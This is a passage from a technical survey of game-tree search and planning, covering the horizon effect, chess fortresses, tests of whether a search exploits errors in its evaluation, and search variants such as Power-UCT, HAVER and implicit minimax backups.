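A program can also take a real gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can promote a pawn, but Black can give up a knight for it. Two preparatory bishop moves would force the pawn through without allowing this, but a three-ply search doesn't reach that better result, so the program takes the smaller gain.

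Greenblatt's 1967 chess program checked a promising new line by searching it two plies further. The extra search reveals a threat like ...c4, which takes one move to carry out, but misses a threat that needs two quiet moves. Berliner concluded that searching deeper doesn't remove the problem, and remarked that examples are easy to construct for any depth.

### Fortresses

The horizon effect depends on something that happens just after the search stops, but the evaluation of a fortress is wrong even though nothing is about to happen.

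*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) takes its main example from an endgame manual by the chess trainer Mark Dvoretsky. White can capture the black queen with a knight (1.Na4xb6), and Black recaptures with a pawn. On Shannon's values, this wins six pawns' worth of material, and every leading program of the time chose the capture. But Black then closes the position with a few more pawn moves, and White's queen can't get through, even though Black has only a bishop against it.

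In Dvoretsky's winning plan, White leaves the black queen alone, moves the white queen to d2, brings the king to a4 by way of b3, and then takes the knight by a long route to b3, where it helps to win the pawn on a5. These preparations alone take seven moves and win no material, so a program that mainly counts pieces is unlikely to prefer them to winning a queen immediately.

The chess program Rybka scored the blocked position between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns in White's favour at every depth from 2 to 20, although the position is a draw. The material count is correct, but the evaluation wrongly treats extra material as a sign that White will win this kind of position.

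Searching further doesn't correct the score, because the positions it reaches have the same extra material and the same blockade. The evaluation is wrong by about the same amount in each of them, so taking the highest, lowest or average score doesn't remove the error. Quiescence search doesn't help either, since there is nothing worth capturing. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which would give the search an exact result. But that is 100 plies away, and the stronger side can restart the count by moving a pawn.

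In Dvoretsky's example, the value is too high and the programs choose the wrong move. They would presumably take the queen at a shallow depth too, so the example doesn't show that more search makes the choice worse.

An engine may greatly misjudge the value of a fortress and still choose the right moves. *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) discusses a position that the mathematician Roger Penrose had publicised as a test of machine understanding. White can draw easily. Engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, but they still defend perfectly as White. In another of Friedel's positions, White can draw only by giving up a bishop and then locking the pawns together. There, engines playing White misjudge the blocked position, choose a different move and lose.

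### A score that stops rising

Guid and Bratko used the flat score to detect fortresses. When a position is winning, a deeper search should find more progress, such as another pawn won or a king driven towards the edge, and the score should rise. If the score is high but stops changing beyond a certain depth, the stronger side may have no way to make progress. Their second sign is that several moves end up with the same score because none of them achieves anything. In one elementary fortress, Rybka's scores for five moves were practically identical from depth 9 onwards.

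They then ran Rybka and another strong program, Houdini, to depth 20 on 12 positions that Dvoretsky had classified as fortresses. In all 12, both programs' scores levelled off, though Houdini's fluctuated slightly.

Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who had worked on IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, suggested nearly the same rule to Friedel in 2017. He argued that there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and that evaluation stays stable.

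Fortresses produced flat scores in the experiment, but a detector must also avoid flagging winning positions. Guid and Bratko did not test a comparable set of winning positions, so their result gives no rate of false alarms. That rate matters a great deal if fortresses are rare. Suppose one in 100 positions with a large material lead is a fortress, and the test flags every fortress but also 10% of the winning positions. Out of 1,000 positions, it would flag 10 fortresses and 99 winning positions, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. Guid and Bratko also give no exact threshold for a flat score, and they say the method needs a more detailed formulation and a statistically significant set of test cases.

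Their own paper contains two wins that the simple form of the test would misjudge. One is another position from Dvoretsky's book, where White seems unable to get through but wins by offering a pawn with 1.g3-g4. Whichever way Black captures, White pushes a second pawn and breaks open the position. Rybka's scores for its highest-ranked moves nevertheless stay practically the same up to depth 20.

With its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend 1.g3-g4 even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the breakthrough became its first choice at depth 17. Programs normally save time by not calculating exact scores for moves that look inferior, as this one does because it loses material. The move's score started low but rose steadily between depths 2 and 10, while the scores of the preferred moves stayed flat. Guid and Bratko therefore recommend that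 when the best line stops improving, the program should score all the moves and look more closely at any whose score is rising. On their computer, scoring every move to depth 12 took less than 10 seconds, but they acknowledge that this is often too slow for tournament play.

The other win is the endgame of king and rook against king. An older version of Rybka gave every winning position in it the same score, 4.92, at any search depth of 4 or more, unless the search was deep enough to find checkmate. Its evaluation didn't reward progress toward mate, even though White can always force it.

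The same version is also a rare case of a real chess program that seems to play worse when it searches further. Guid and Bratko had it play 100 games against a perfect defence, from positions where White could force mate in 16 moves. At a depth of 10 plies, it failed to win 19 of them within the 50-move limit. At a depth of 2, where its scores still varied from position to position, it won every game, in considerably fewer moves. The comparison is a little loose, because the games at depth 2 started from randomly chosen positions, some of which may have been easier. The deeper search gave the positions equal scores, so the program had no basis for choosing among them, much as in Nau's theorem about games with many moves. It wasn't steering towards overrated positions, since all the positions really were wins. Later versions of Rybka no longer had the problem.

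One reader of Friedel's article posted a harder case, a 1981 study by Paul Lamford in which White appears to be stuck behind a solid wall of pawns but can win. Another suggested that White could rearrange its pieces and then sacrifice the queen, and thought Illescas's rule would wrongly declare the position a draw. A third argued that positions that only look like fortresses are probably far more common than real fortresses, so a program that scores both kinds as wins may be making the less harmful mistake.

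### Using the 50-move rule

A simpler remedy is to discount an advantage the longer it lasts without progress. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an account of how Stockfish adopted its neural network, the engine scales its evaluation towards zero as the number of moves without a capture or pawn move approaches 50.

This gives the program a new way to raise its score. Suppose the scaling is proportional and the program is seven pawns ahead after 40 such moves, so that its score has shrunk to $7 \times 10/50 = 1.4$. If it gives away a pawn, the capture restarts the count and the score jumps to 6. The sacrifice looks like a large improvement, although the position was a draw before and may be worse now. A contributor to TalkChess' *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress* warns that programs make pointless sacrifices to restart the count in drawn positions, and often end up in lost ones.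 In his own program, he raised the bonus for pawn moves once the count had passed 25 moves by each side, so that it used its pieces to make progress first and its pawns later.

### Fortresses and neural evaluations

Replacing the hand-designed evaluation with a neural network doesn't remove the problem by itself. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero, which combines MCTS with a network trained by self-play, on a set of 53 fortresses and positions like Penrose's. With a million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 3.64% of them.

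They then let it start some of its training games from the test positions, without showing it the solutions, and the figure rose to 96.23%.

| Training games started from | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games only | 3.64% |
| The test positions themselves | 96.23% |
| A random part of the set, tested on the rest | 88.24% |
| One Penrose position, tested on another | 11.76% |

The network can therefore learn to judge fortresses, but it needs training on positions much like the ones it will evaluate. Zahavy and colleagues note that people composed these puzzles to fool computers, and that AlphaZero was unlikely to encounter anything similar in its own games. They also used a quicker, weaker training set-up for this experiment.

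Two of the positions were evaluated both with and without search. Both were draws, but without search, the version of the network not trained on puzzles predicted a win for White in each. Search corrected this to a draw in one position but changed it to a loss for White in the other, so the value went from too high to too low. Two positions are too few to show which result is more common, but they show that search doesn't always make a network's overestimate larger.

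Other networks have done much better on particular fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, was losing to Stockfish but drew by building a fortress. Stockfish scored one of the positions at +7 after examining 11 billion nodes, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 corresponds roughly to a winning chance of over 99%.

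Without any search, Monroe and Chalmers's largest network gave the same position a 76.3% chance of a draw and picked the only move that holds the draw. Stockfish had used a neural evaluation since 2020, so having a network can't by itself explain the difference. Stockfish relies on a small, fast network and a vast search, while Leela uses a much larger network and examines far fewer positions. In this fortress, Stockfish's extra search didn't make up for its weaker evaluation. But Monroe and Chalmers built the network and chose the position to illustrate its strengths, so the example is weak evidence of how often either engine misjudges a fortress.

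Recent versions of Stockfish may have narrowed the gap. The developers of Stockfish 18 say that it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. They credit several changes to the search, including "correction history", which adjusts the evaluation using patterns found during the search. The developers of Stockfish 19's new network used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Neither announcement gives figures for fortresses.

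Leela has also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design raised Leela's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, by more than 100 points, and that versions using it finished ahead of Stockfish in three major computer tournaments. But fortresses are uncommon in whole games, so an engine could win such tournaments and still misjudge most of the fortresses it meets.

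## How can one test whether a search is exploiting its evaluation?

The flat-score test for fortresses uses only the program's own scores, so it can't show whether those scores are right. A stronger test needs something outside the search, such as the final result, a table of exact values, a second evaluation, or a simulator that can carry out the plan.

### Comparing predictions with results

The easiest test is to record the value the planner assigns to its choice, let it continue, and subtract the actual result. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) applies this to agents that learn a value for each action. It takes the average predicted value and subtracts the average return the agent collects when it nearly always picks its highest-rated action. A positive difference means the values are too high on average. If an episode stops early, the agent's own prediction fills in the rest of the return,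 which can hide part of the error.

The result also depends on how well the planner plays afterwards. A chess program that correctly evaluates a position as winning and then blunders will appear to have overrated it.

An evaluation's values can be higher or lower than the actual returns. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compared the values of TD-MPC2, a control program that plans with a learned model, with the average return of its policy over 100 episodes. The values were persistently too high, although TD-MPC2 still performs strongly on some tasks. When *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's value network to score the actions of a stronger program, the values were too low.

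An evaluation that overrates every state equally would also produce a positive difference, so to test whether the planner *selects* overrated states, one has to measure the same difference for a random sample of the candidates. Suppose a planner makes three decisions with three candidates each, and a simulator shows what each candidate would have led to.

| Decision | Chosen: score, result | Second: score, result | Third: score, result |
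|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 5 | 6, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 7, 5 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 9, 5 | 6, 5 | 5, 6 |

The chosen candidates scored 3, 2 and 4 points too high, an average of 3. The average over all nine candidates is 1, so a random candidate is overrated by 1 on average, and selection adds another 2. If every score had been 1 too high, both averages would be 1.

The planner lost value only in the third decision, where it got 5 but could have had 6. Its average loss is a third of a point, even though it overrated its choices by 3. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare treatments, makes the same distinction. The overestimate is the winner's estimated value minus its true value, while the *regret* is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one.

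If the evaluation overrates the states the planner chooses more than other states, the cause could be the optimizer's curse or a blind spot. A blind spot is more likely if most of the excess comes from one kind of state, or if the excess rises sharply when the planner considers ten times as many candidates.

The random sample should come from the candidates the planner could have chosen, not from the data used to build the evaluation. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes planners that use a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the effects of actions. Their plans lead to states that were rare or absent in the network's training data, where its errors are large. Comparing the planner's choices with training states would detect this, but it couldn't show whether the planner also picks the most overrated of the unfamiliar states.

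The results must also be measured with something other than the evaluation. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that all but two of 55 papers on data-driven decision-making judged their decisions with a model estimated from data, a method known to produce inflated estimates. They also built an artificial refugee-matching problem in which no way of assigning people can beat random assignment, so any improvement estimated by a model there must be spurious.

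### Measuring against exact values

In a solved game, one can check the evaluation's values and the search's choices directly. Chess has *endgame tablebases*, which list the result with best play for every position with few pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that programs compute them by working backwards from finished positions. Public tablebases now cover endgames with up to seven pieces.

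Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, use exact solvers for Connect Four and for the connection game Hex on a small board. They measure two quantities for each position $s$:

$$\text{value error} = |V^*(s) - V(s)|, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the true value of the position, $V(s)$ is the program's estimate of it, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the true value of the move $a$ that the program picks. The value error doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, so a test for over-valuation should use the signed difference $V(s) - V^*(s)$.

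Squared errors also don't show whether a value was too high or too low. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compared AlphaZero's values with the true ones across the legal states of a game small enough to allow the comparison. A cluster of states had a squared error above 3.5, out of a maximum of 4. In these states AlphaZero confidently predicted a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one, and only the second kind of error is an over-valuation.

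*Predicting The Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree* (2013) proposes a measure, the *rate of heuristic flaw*, that depends only on how the evaluation ranks positions. It is the probability that a position is won, given that the evaluation rates some lost position at least as high.

In *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022), Haque, Wei and Müller tested Leela on endgames with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. In the endgame with one pawn on each side, which has 4.7 million positions, a strong network made 20,884 mistakes without search and 423 with 400 simulations. More search generally reduced mistakes, though in a few endgames the error rate rose from one search budget to the next larger one.

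Exact values can reveal the effect of a single decision. White is winning in two of their positions, but one tempting move in each only draws, which lowers the value from +1 to 0 on Leela's scale.

| Network's value of a winning move | Network's value of the drawing move | Choice without search | Choice with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.15 | Winning move | Drawing move up to 1,600 simulations, winning move from 2,700 |
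| 0.85 | 0.91 | Drawing move | Drawing move until about 12,000 simulations |

In the top row, a moderate amount of search makes the choice worse, but mainly because the program underrates the winning move by 0.89. It overrates the drawing move by only 0.15. In the bottom row, the main error is an over-valuation of 0.91, but the program would have chosen the same move without search. Counting mistakes alone would not distinguish these cases.

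Sorting mistakes by type of position can expose a systematic error. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) did this in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* for endgames in which Black has only a king and a pawn. With a queen and rook against the pawn, Stockfish without search made 2,388 mistakes in won positions. White was attacking the pawn in 87% of them, compared with 57.5% of the positions where Stockfish chose correctly. Sadmine and colleagues also tried a 400-node search in four endgames, and it greatly reduced the mistakes.

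Exact values can support all three claims if one compares several search budgets. But they exist only for small problems, and a program that plays well with four pieces may still misjudge a fortress with 20. The count of mistakes also excludes wasted moves, so a program that keeps a winning position but never makes progress would get a perfect score. Haque and colleagues leave open how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule.

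### Plotting the quality of decisions against the budget

When comparing search budgets, one has to judge each choice by a standard independent of the search's own score, because a planner that minimises a predicted cost usually lowers that cost further by searching longer, whether or not the plan gets better.

Nguyen and Ramanujan's UCT experiments took this form in artificial games. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) ran the same kind of test on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which is modelled on AlphaZero. They used late endgames that an exact solver can handle and doubled KataGo's search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. With a weak network, the share of correct moves on the harder problems rose steadily to about 60%, but with a strong network it rose at first and then began to fall.

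In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move when it searched further. Husna and Müller found that KataGo gave winning and losing moves similar values, so a correct choice was partly luck. They don't conclude that the longer search was drawn to overrated moves. In another problem, KataGo had a winning move but estimated its chance of winning at less than 40% after every move. It undervalued the position and still chose a losing move.

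The two harder sets have only 22 problems each, so one problem changes the success rate by 4.5 percentage points. An average can also hide changes that offset each other. If a larger budget corrects ten choices and makes nine correct ones wrong, the curve rises only slightly, so one should count both kinds of change.

In a single-player game, one can judge a search by the final score. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) added a tree search to trained agents for Atari video games. The search used the game's own emulator, so the predicted states and rewards were exact. In various games it lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was particularly severe at depth 1, so the harm didn't simply grow with depth.

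Hallak and colleagues then looked at where the search had led the agents, and found that in the game Frostbite, the agent and its one-step search agreed on only 2% of moves. The agent's value estimates were also about twice as consistent with what followed for the actions it usually took as for other actions. This supports their explanation that the search moved towards states the agent had rarely visited in training, where some value estimates were far too high.

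### Swapping the evaluation while keeping the search

UCT can get worse with more search even if every new state receives its true value, so performance that falls with more search isn't enough to show that the evaluation is at fault. One can find out by keeping the search and its budget fixed and replacing the evaluation with a perfect one. The original evaluation was at fault if the choices become good, and the search was at fault if they stay bad.

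When no perfect evaluation is available, one can replace the search's evaluation with an independent one. In the version that Boige and colleagues call *cross-inference*, a different network scores the leaves, while the search keeps its usual network for suggesting moves and the same number of simulations. Their own value network improved the play of an existing program, MiniZero, in Othello and 9×9 Go, so at least some of MiniZero's weakness must come from its evaluation.

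One test is to have an independent evaluation rescore both the states the search chose and a random sample of candidates. If the new scores are lower than the original ones mainly for the chosen states, that suggests the search is selecting states that the original evaluation overrates. This test is more direct than checking whether play improves with a new evaluation, since play could also improve because the old evaluation was less informative. But the two evaluations can make the same errors, especially if they were built from similar data.

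One can also start with a perfect evaluation and damage it, as Sadikov and colleagues did when they added noise to the rook-endgame table.

A planner with a world model has a third part that can fail, since the model may predict the wrong state even when the planner scores that state correctly. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this fault in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The planners all searched four moves ahead and scored the end states with exact values, and they differed only in their models' prediction errors.

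| Where the model's errors lie | Total prediction error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 0.020 | 97% |
| Only in irrelevant details, such as a moving distractor | 0.151 | 97% |
| Mostly in the agent, key and door | 0.152 | 37% |

Since the search and the evaluation were the same in every row, the 60-point loss comes from the predictions. The two faulty models have almost the same total error, so one could not tell from the usual measure of accuracy which is unsafe to plan with. Success rates alone don't show whether the planner picked plans with errors in their favor or lost track of the key.

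### Executing the plan at every stage

Many planners improve one plan over a series of iterations. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, propose executing the plan after every iteration, each time from the same starting state, to see whether the planner finds a working plan and then gives it up.

They tested *latent* world models, which predict the future as a list of visual features instead of a picture. The planner searches for actions whose predicted end state is closest to the features of a goal image. Their main planner was the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). In each of 30 iterations, it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal features, and centres the next round of sampling on those. They also tested *MPPI*, another sampling-based planner.

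Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from adversarial images, which someone has altered until a classifier confidently mislabels them. The planner's *adversarial rate* is

$$\frac{\text{problems solved by the plan of some iteration but not by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved by the plan of some iteration}}$$

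On Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door between two rooms, CEM's success rate with the DINO-WM model peaked at 56% after 11 iterations. It then fell to 39% after 30 iterations and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. CEM found a successful plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%).

Tian and colleagues applied the test to 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. The last two columns show how often the final plan succeeded without and with their remedy, the *round-trip check*.

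| World model, task, planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 62% | 72% |
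| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 92% |

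Tian and colleagues conclude that the top seven need repair. (For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the average of the sampled plans, while the success rates refer to one sampled plan.)

The rate can overstate the harm from extra search, because it counts a problem as solved at some iteration if any of up to 30 plans works. If every iteration's plan had an independent 90% chance of working, some iteration would solve practically every problem, and the final plan would fail on 10% of them by chance. Rates of a few percent may therefore reflect no harm at all. Even the 52% on Wall, which corresponds to 64 problems, overstates the harm. The best single iteration solved about 83 problems and the last one solved 58, a net loss of about 25.

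On all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare the earlier successful plan with the final failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. The search therefore dropped the successful plan because the failing one scored better under the model's predictions, not by accident. They computed the "true cost" by applying the same scoring rule to the state the simulator reached, so the gap between predicted and true cost comes from the model's predictions, not from the rule.

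They also measured how strongly the planner was selecting for errors by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. On Wall, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20, so most of the predicted difference by then was model error.

The cause on Wall was a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated the effect of the agent's actions, and the planner chose actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%, whereas retraining on the uncorrected positions barely helped.

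The planner had optimised its plans so that the model's predictions looked like success, and none of the scores computed from those predictions reliably identified the bad plans. On Wall, a failing plan had a higher predicted cost than a successful one in about 51% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The best of the other scores reached 63%, on Cube.

The round-trip check instead tests whether a plan is consistent with its own prediction. A small network looks at two consecutive predicted states and infers what action would lead from one to the other. If that differs from the planned action, the planner adds a penalty to the plan's cost:

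$$\tilde c = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, $r$ the average squared mismatch, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The two $\sigma$ terms, the standard deviations over the current candidates, put cost and mismatch on the same scale. These models predict only one state for every five actions, and many action sequences lead to the same state. For example, moves of 2, 2, 0, −1 and 0 end in the same place as 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. A version that estimated each action separately raised success on Wall to 64%, compared with 76% for the sum.

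The check lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 10% and increased planning time by at most 3.1% on the tasks where Tian and colleagues timed it. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave only 56% success, and tripling the number of candidates gave 45%. With the check, success rose for all seven planners that needed repair, significantly for five, but mostly fell for the other six, which is a reason to run the test before adding the check.

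The benefit is smaller when the agent replans while acting. On Cube, success with replanning rose from 70% to 81%, but on Wall it rose only from 88% to 89%. The standard procedure on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, before the plans get worse. Someone who measured only success with replanning would therefore have missed the problem.

The check can't detect a prediction that is wrong but consistent with the planned actions. The test requires a simulator, or a real system that can be reset after every failed plan. It is easier to run on a chess or Go program, where one only has to record the preferred move at each stage of the search and compare it with an exact solution. The KataGo problem in which the search abandoned the winning move would count as solved and then lost.

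## Which changes to the search reduce over-valuation?

A designer who can't repair an evaluation can still change how the search uses it. The search can combine values differently as it passes them up the tree, weigh the heuristic against other evidence, or sometimes choose an option that doesn't have the highest score. Most tests of these changes measure only games won or reward collected, so they don't show whether the values became less inflated. Tests of an estimator called HAVER also measured errors in the values.

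### Backing up a value between the average and the maximum

In Coulom's Go program, averages ran somewhat low, and maximums ran far too high when there were few simulations. Dam and colleagues use a *power mean*, which lies between the two, in an algorithm they call Power-UCT. If a state has $K$ moves, and move $i$ has $n_i$ of the state's $n$ visits and a value of $\bar X_i$, the state's value is

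$$V = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\bar X_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The values must not be negative. With $p = 1$, this is UCT's ordinary average. As $p$ grows, higher values get more weight and the result approaches the maximum. The following example has two states with two moves each.

| $p$ | 75 visits at 0.6, 25 visits at 0.2 | 95 visits at 0.5, 5 visits at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
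| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the values in the middle column are accurate, the state is worth 0.60, because the player can pick the better move. A low $p$ therefore underrates it. In the right-hand column, suppose both moves are really worth 0.5 and one scored higher by luck in its five visits. The maximum overrates this state by 0.40, but $p = 4$ overrates it by only 0.05, because a move with few visits has little weight.

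Dam and colleagues tested the method on problems without an opponent. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In PocMan, an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

| Problem and simulations per move | Average | Power mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 16,384 (success rate) | 23% | 32% | 36% |
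| FrozenLake, 262,144 (success rate) | 69% | 81% | 69% |
| PocMan, 1,024 (reward) | 30.9 | 29.1 | 14.8 |
| PocMan, 65,536 (reward) | 32.4 | 53.3 | 15.0 |

The power mean used $p = 2.2$ in FrozenLake and $p = 10$ in PocMan. In PocMan, backing up the maximum earned about half as much reward as backing up the average, and running 64 times as many simulations didn't help. This is consistent with lucky results inflating the maximum's values, but the experiment measured only reward, and Dam and colleagues leave the bias of the power mean to future work. Power-UCT wasn't always the best method. MENTS, which backs up a softened maximum, earned 54.1 in PocMan with only 1,024 simulations.

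The extra computation is negligible, but $p$ has to be tuned for each problem, which Dam and colleagues did by raising it until performance began to fall. A larger $p$ also weakens the theoretical guarantee. For the ordinary average, the bound on the bias includes the term $K^D/n$, where $D$ is the depth of the tree and $n$ is the number of iterations. For the power mean this term becomes $K^D/n^{1/p}$, so shrinking it tenfold takes 10 times as many iterations with $p = 1$ and 1,000 times as many with $p = 3$. In practice, though, the search often learned faster with a higher $p$. In a text-copying task with 144 possible actions, a search with 8,192 simulations earned the full reward of 40 in every run with $p = 3$, but 34.7 with the ordinary average.

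None of this corrects a systematic error. If the heuristic overrates both moves by 0.2, the power mean rises by about 0.2 whatever $p$ is.

### Correcting the bias of the maximum

*HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2025) studies how to estimate the highest of several true values from noisy samples. Hado van Hasselt proposed one method, the *double estimator*, in 2010. It splits each option's samples in half, picks the option with the highest average in the first half, and reports that option's average in the second half.

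The method picks an option using the first half of the samples and estimates its value using the second half. Because the halves are independent, the estimate is right on average for the option picked. But the method sometimes picks an inferior option, so its estimate of the highest value is too low on average. Suppose two options are worth 0.6 and 0.5, and the method picks the better one 80% of the time. The expected estimate is then $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.58$. Each step also uses only half the samples, which makes both the pick and the estimate noisier.

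The double estimator doesn't help with a hand-designed evaluation that scores states directly, because evaluating the same state again returns the same score. Splitting an MCTS program's visits into two halves doesn't help much if the heuristic overrates a whole branch, since both halves contain the same error.

HAVER, short for "head averaging", uses all the samples for both steps. It begins by giving each option a margin that shrinks as the option gets more samples. For option $i$, with $N_i$ samples, the margin is

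$$\gamma_i = \sqrt{\frac{72}{N_i}\,\ln\frac{K S}{N_i}}$$

in units of the standard deviation of a single sample. Here $K$ is the number of options, and $S$ is the total number of samples multiplied by the largest number that any option has. The method then takes three steps:

1. It subtracts each option's margin from its average and calls the option with the highest result the *pivot*. An option with a high average from a few lucky samples has a wide margin, so it rarely becomes the pivot.
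2. It keeps every option whose average is no more than the pivot's margin below the pivot's average, provided that the option has at least roughly half as many samples as the pivot.
3. It reports the average of all the options it has kept, weighted by their numbers of samples.

Averaging the estimates of several good options reduces noise. If $K^*$ options tie for best, each has $N$ samples, and $N$ is large enough to rule out the rest, HAVER's squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/(K^*N)$, apart from logarithmic factors. Using only the samples from one option known in advance to be among the best would give a squared error proportional to $1/N$.

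Nguyen et al. simulated 50 advertisements with click rates between 0.2% and 0.5%, showing each one 500 times. HAVER had a smaller squared error and squared bias than the maximum, the double estimator and a weighted average. When they increased the number of advertisements from 30 to 100, the error of the maximum grew, as expected from the optimizer's curse, while the errors of HAVER and the double estimator fell.

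This experiment does test errors in values, but the result may support averaging more than HAVER's way of choosing what to average. With 50 advertisements and 500 samples each, the formula gives a margin of about 1.4 standard deviations of a single result, or roughly 8 percentage points for clicks this rare. The true click rates differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, so HAVER would keep all 50 advertisements and report their overall average. That average is below the highest true rate, but much closer to it than the highest sample average.

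HAVER was also tested in an MCTS program for FrozenLake, this time with slipping turned off. Reaching the goal within 40 steps earned 10 points; otherwise the reward was zero. On a 4×4 grid with 32 to 256 simulations and on an 8×8 grid with 600 to 1,000, the program earned more with HAVER than with the average or the maximum at every budget. These tests measured only reward.

HAVER's theory assumes that samples vary independently around the true value. In a tree search, the results below a move change as the search progresses, and Nguyen and colleagues leave such changing distributions to later work. A blind spot in the heuristic violates the assumption more seriously. If the heuristic gives every state after a move the same inflated score, extra visits shrink the move's margin without lowering its average. That move becomes the pivot, and the accurately scored moves may drop out of HAVER's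 average. Like Bayesian shrinkage with a single error size for all states, HAVER corrects for random errors but not for an error that the heuristic keeps repeating.

### Keeping the heuristic and the playouts apart

A systematic error in an evaluation is easier to counter with evidence that doesn't come from that evaluation. Error-minimizing minimax compares a position's own score with the scores of positions below it in the search tree, but the same evaluation produces both. Playouts that run to the end of the game also have errors, though not necessarily in the same positions.

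Lanctot, Winands and colleagues (2014), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, keep two numbers for each move $a$ in a state $s$. One is the average playout result $\bar X(s,a)$, as in ordinary UCT. The other is $v(s,a)$, the minimax value of the heuristic scores in the part of the tree below the move. When the search decides where to go next, it mixes them:

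$$\hat Q(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,\bar X(s,a) + \alpha\, v(s,a)$$

Suppose move A has a playout average of 0.5 and a heuristic value of 0.3, while move B leads into a blind spot in the heuristic, with a playout average of 0 and a heuristic value of 0.9. If the heuristic has weight $\alpha = 0.4$ and the playouts have the remaining 0.6, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.36, so A ranks higher despite the heuristic's mistake. With $\alpha = 0.6$, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.54, so B ranks higher.

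Unlike in progressive bias, the heuristic's weight doesn't shrink as visits increase. An error of 0.5 in $v$ adds $0.5\alpha$ to the mixed value even after a million visits, unless the search reaches deeper positions that the heuristic scores more accurately or proves that the move wins or loses. A proven result overrides both parts of the mixed value.

Lanctot and colleagues played programs that used the method against the same programs without it. The games were Breakthrough, in which players race to get a piece to the far side of a chessboard, and Lines of Action, in which they try to join all their pieces into one group. Each program had one second per move.

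| Game and opponent | $\alpha$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough, playouts to the end of the game | 0.4 | 82.3% |
| Breakthrough, playouts cut off after 20 moves | 0.4 | 87.2% |
| Breakthrough, best playout settings they found | 0.6 | 63.3% |
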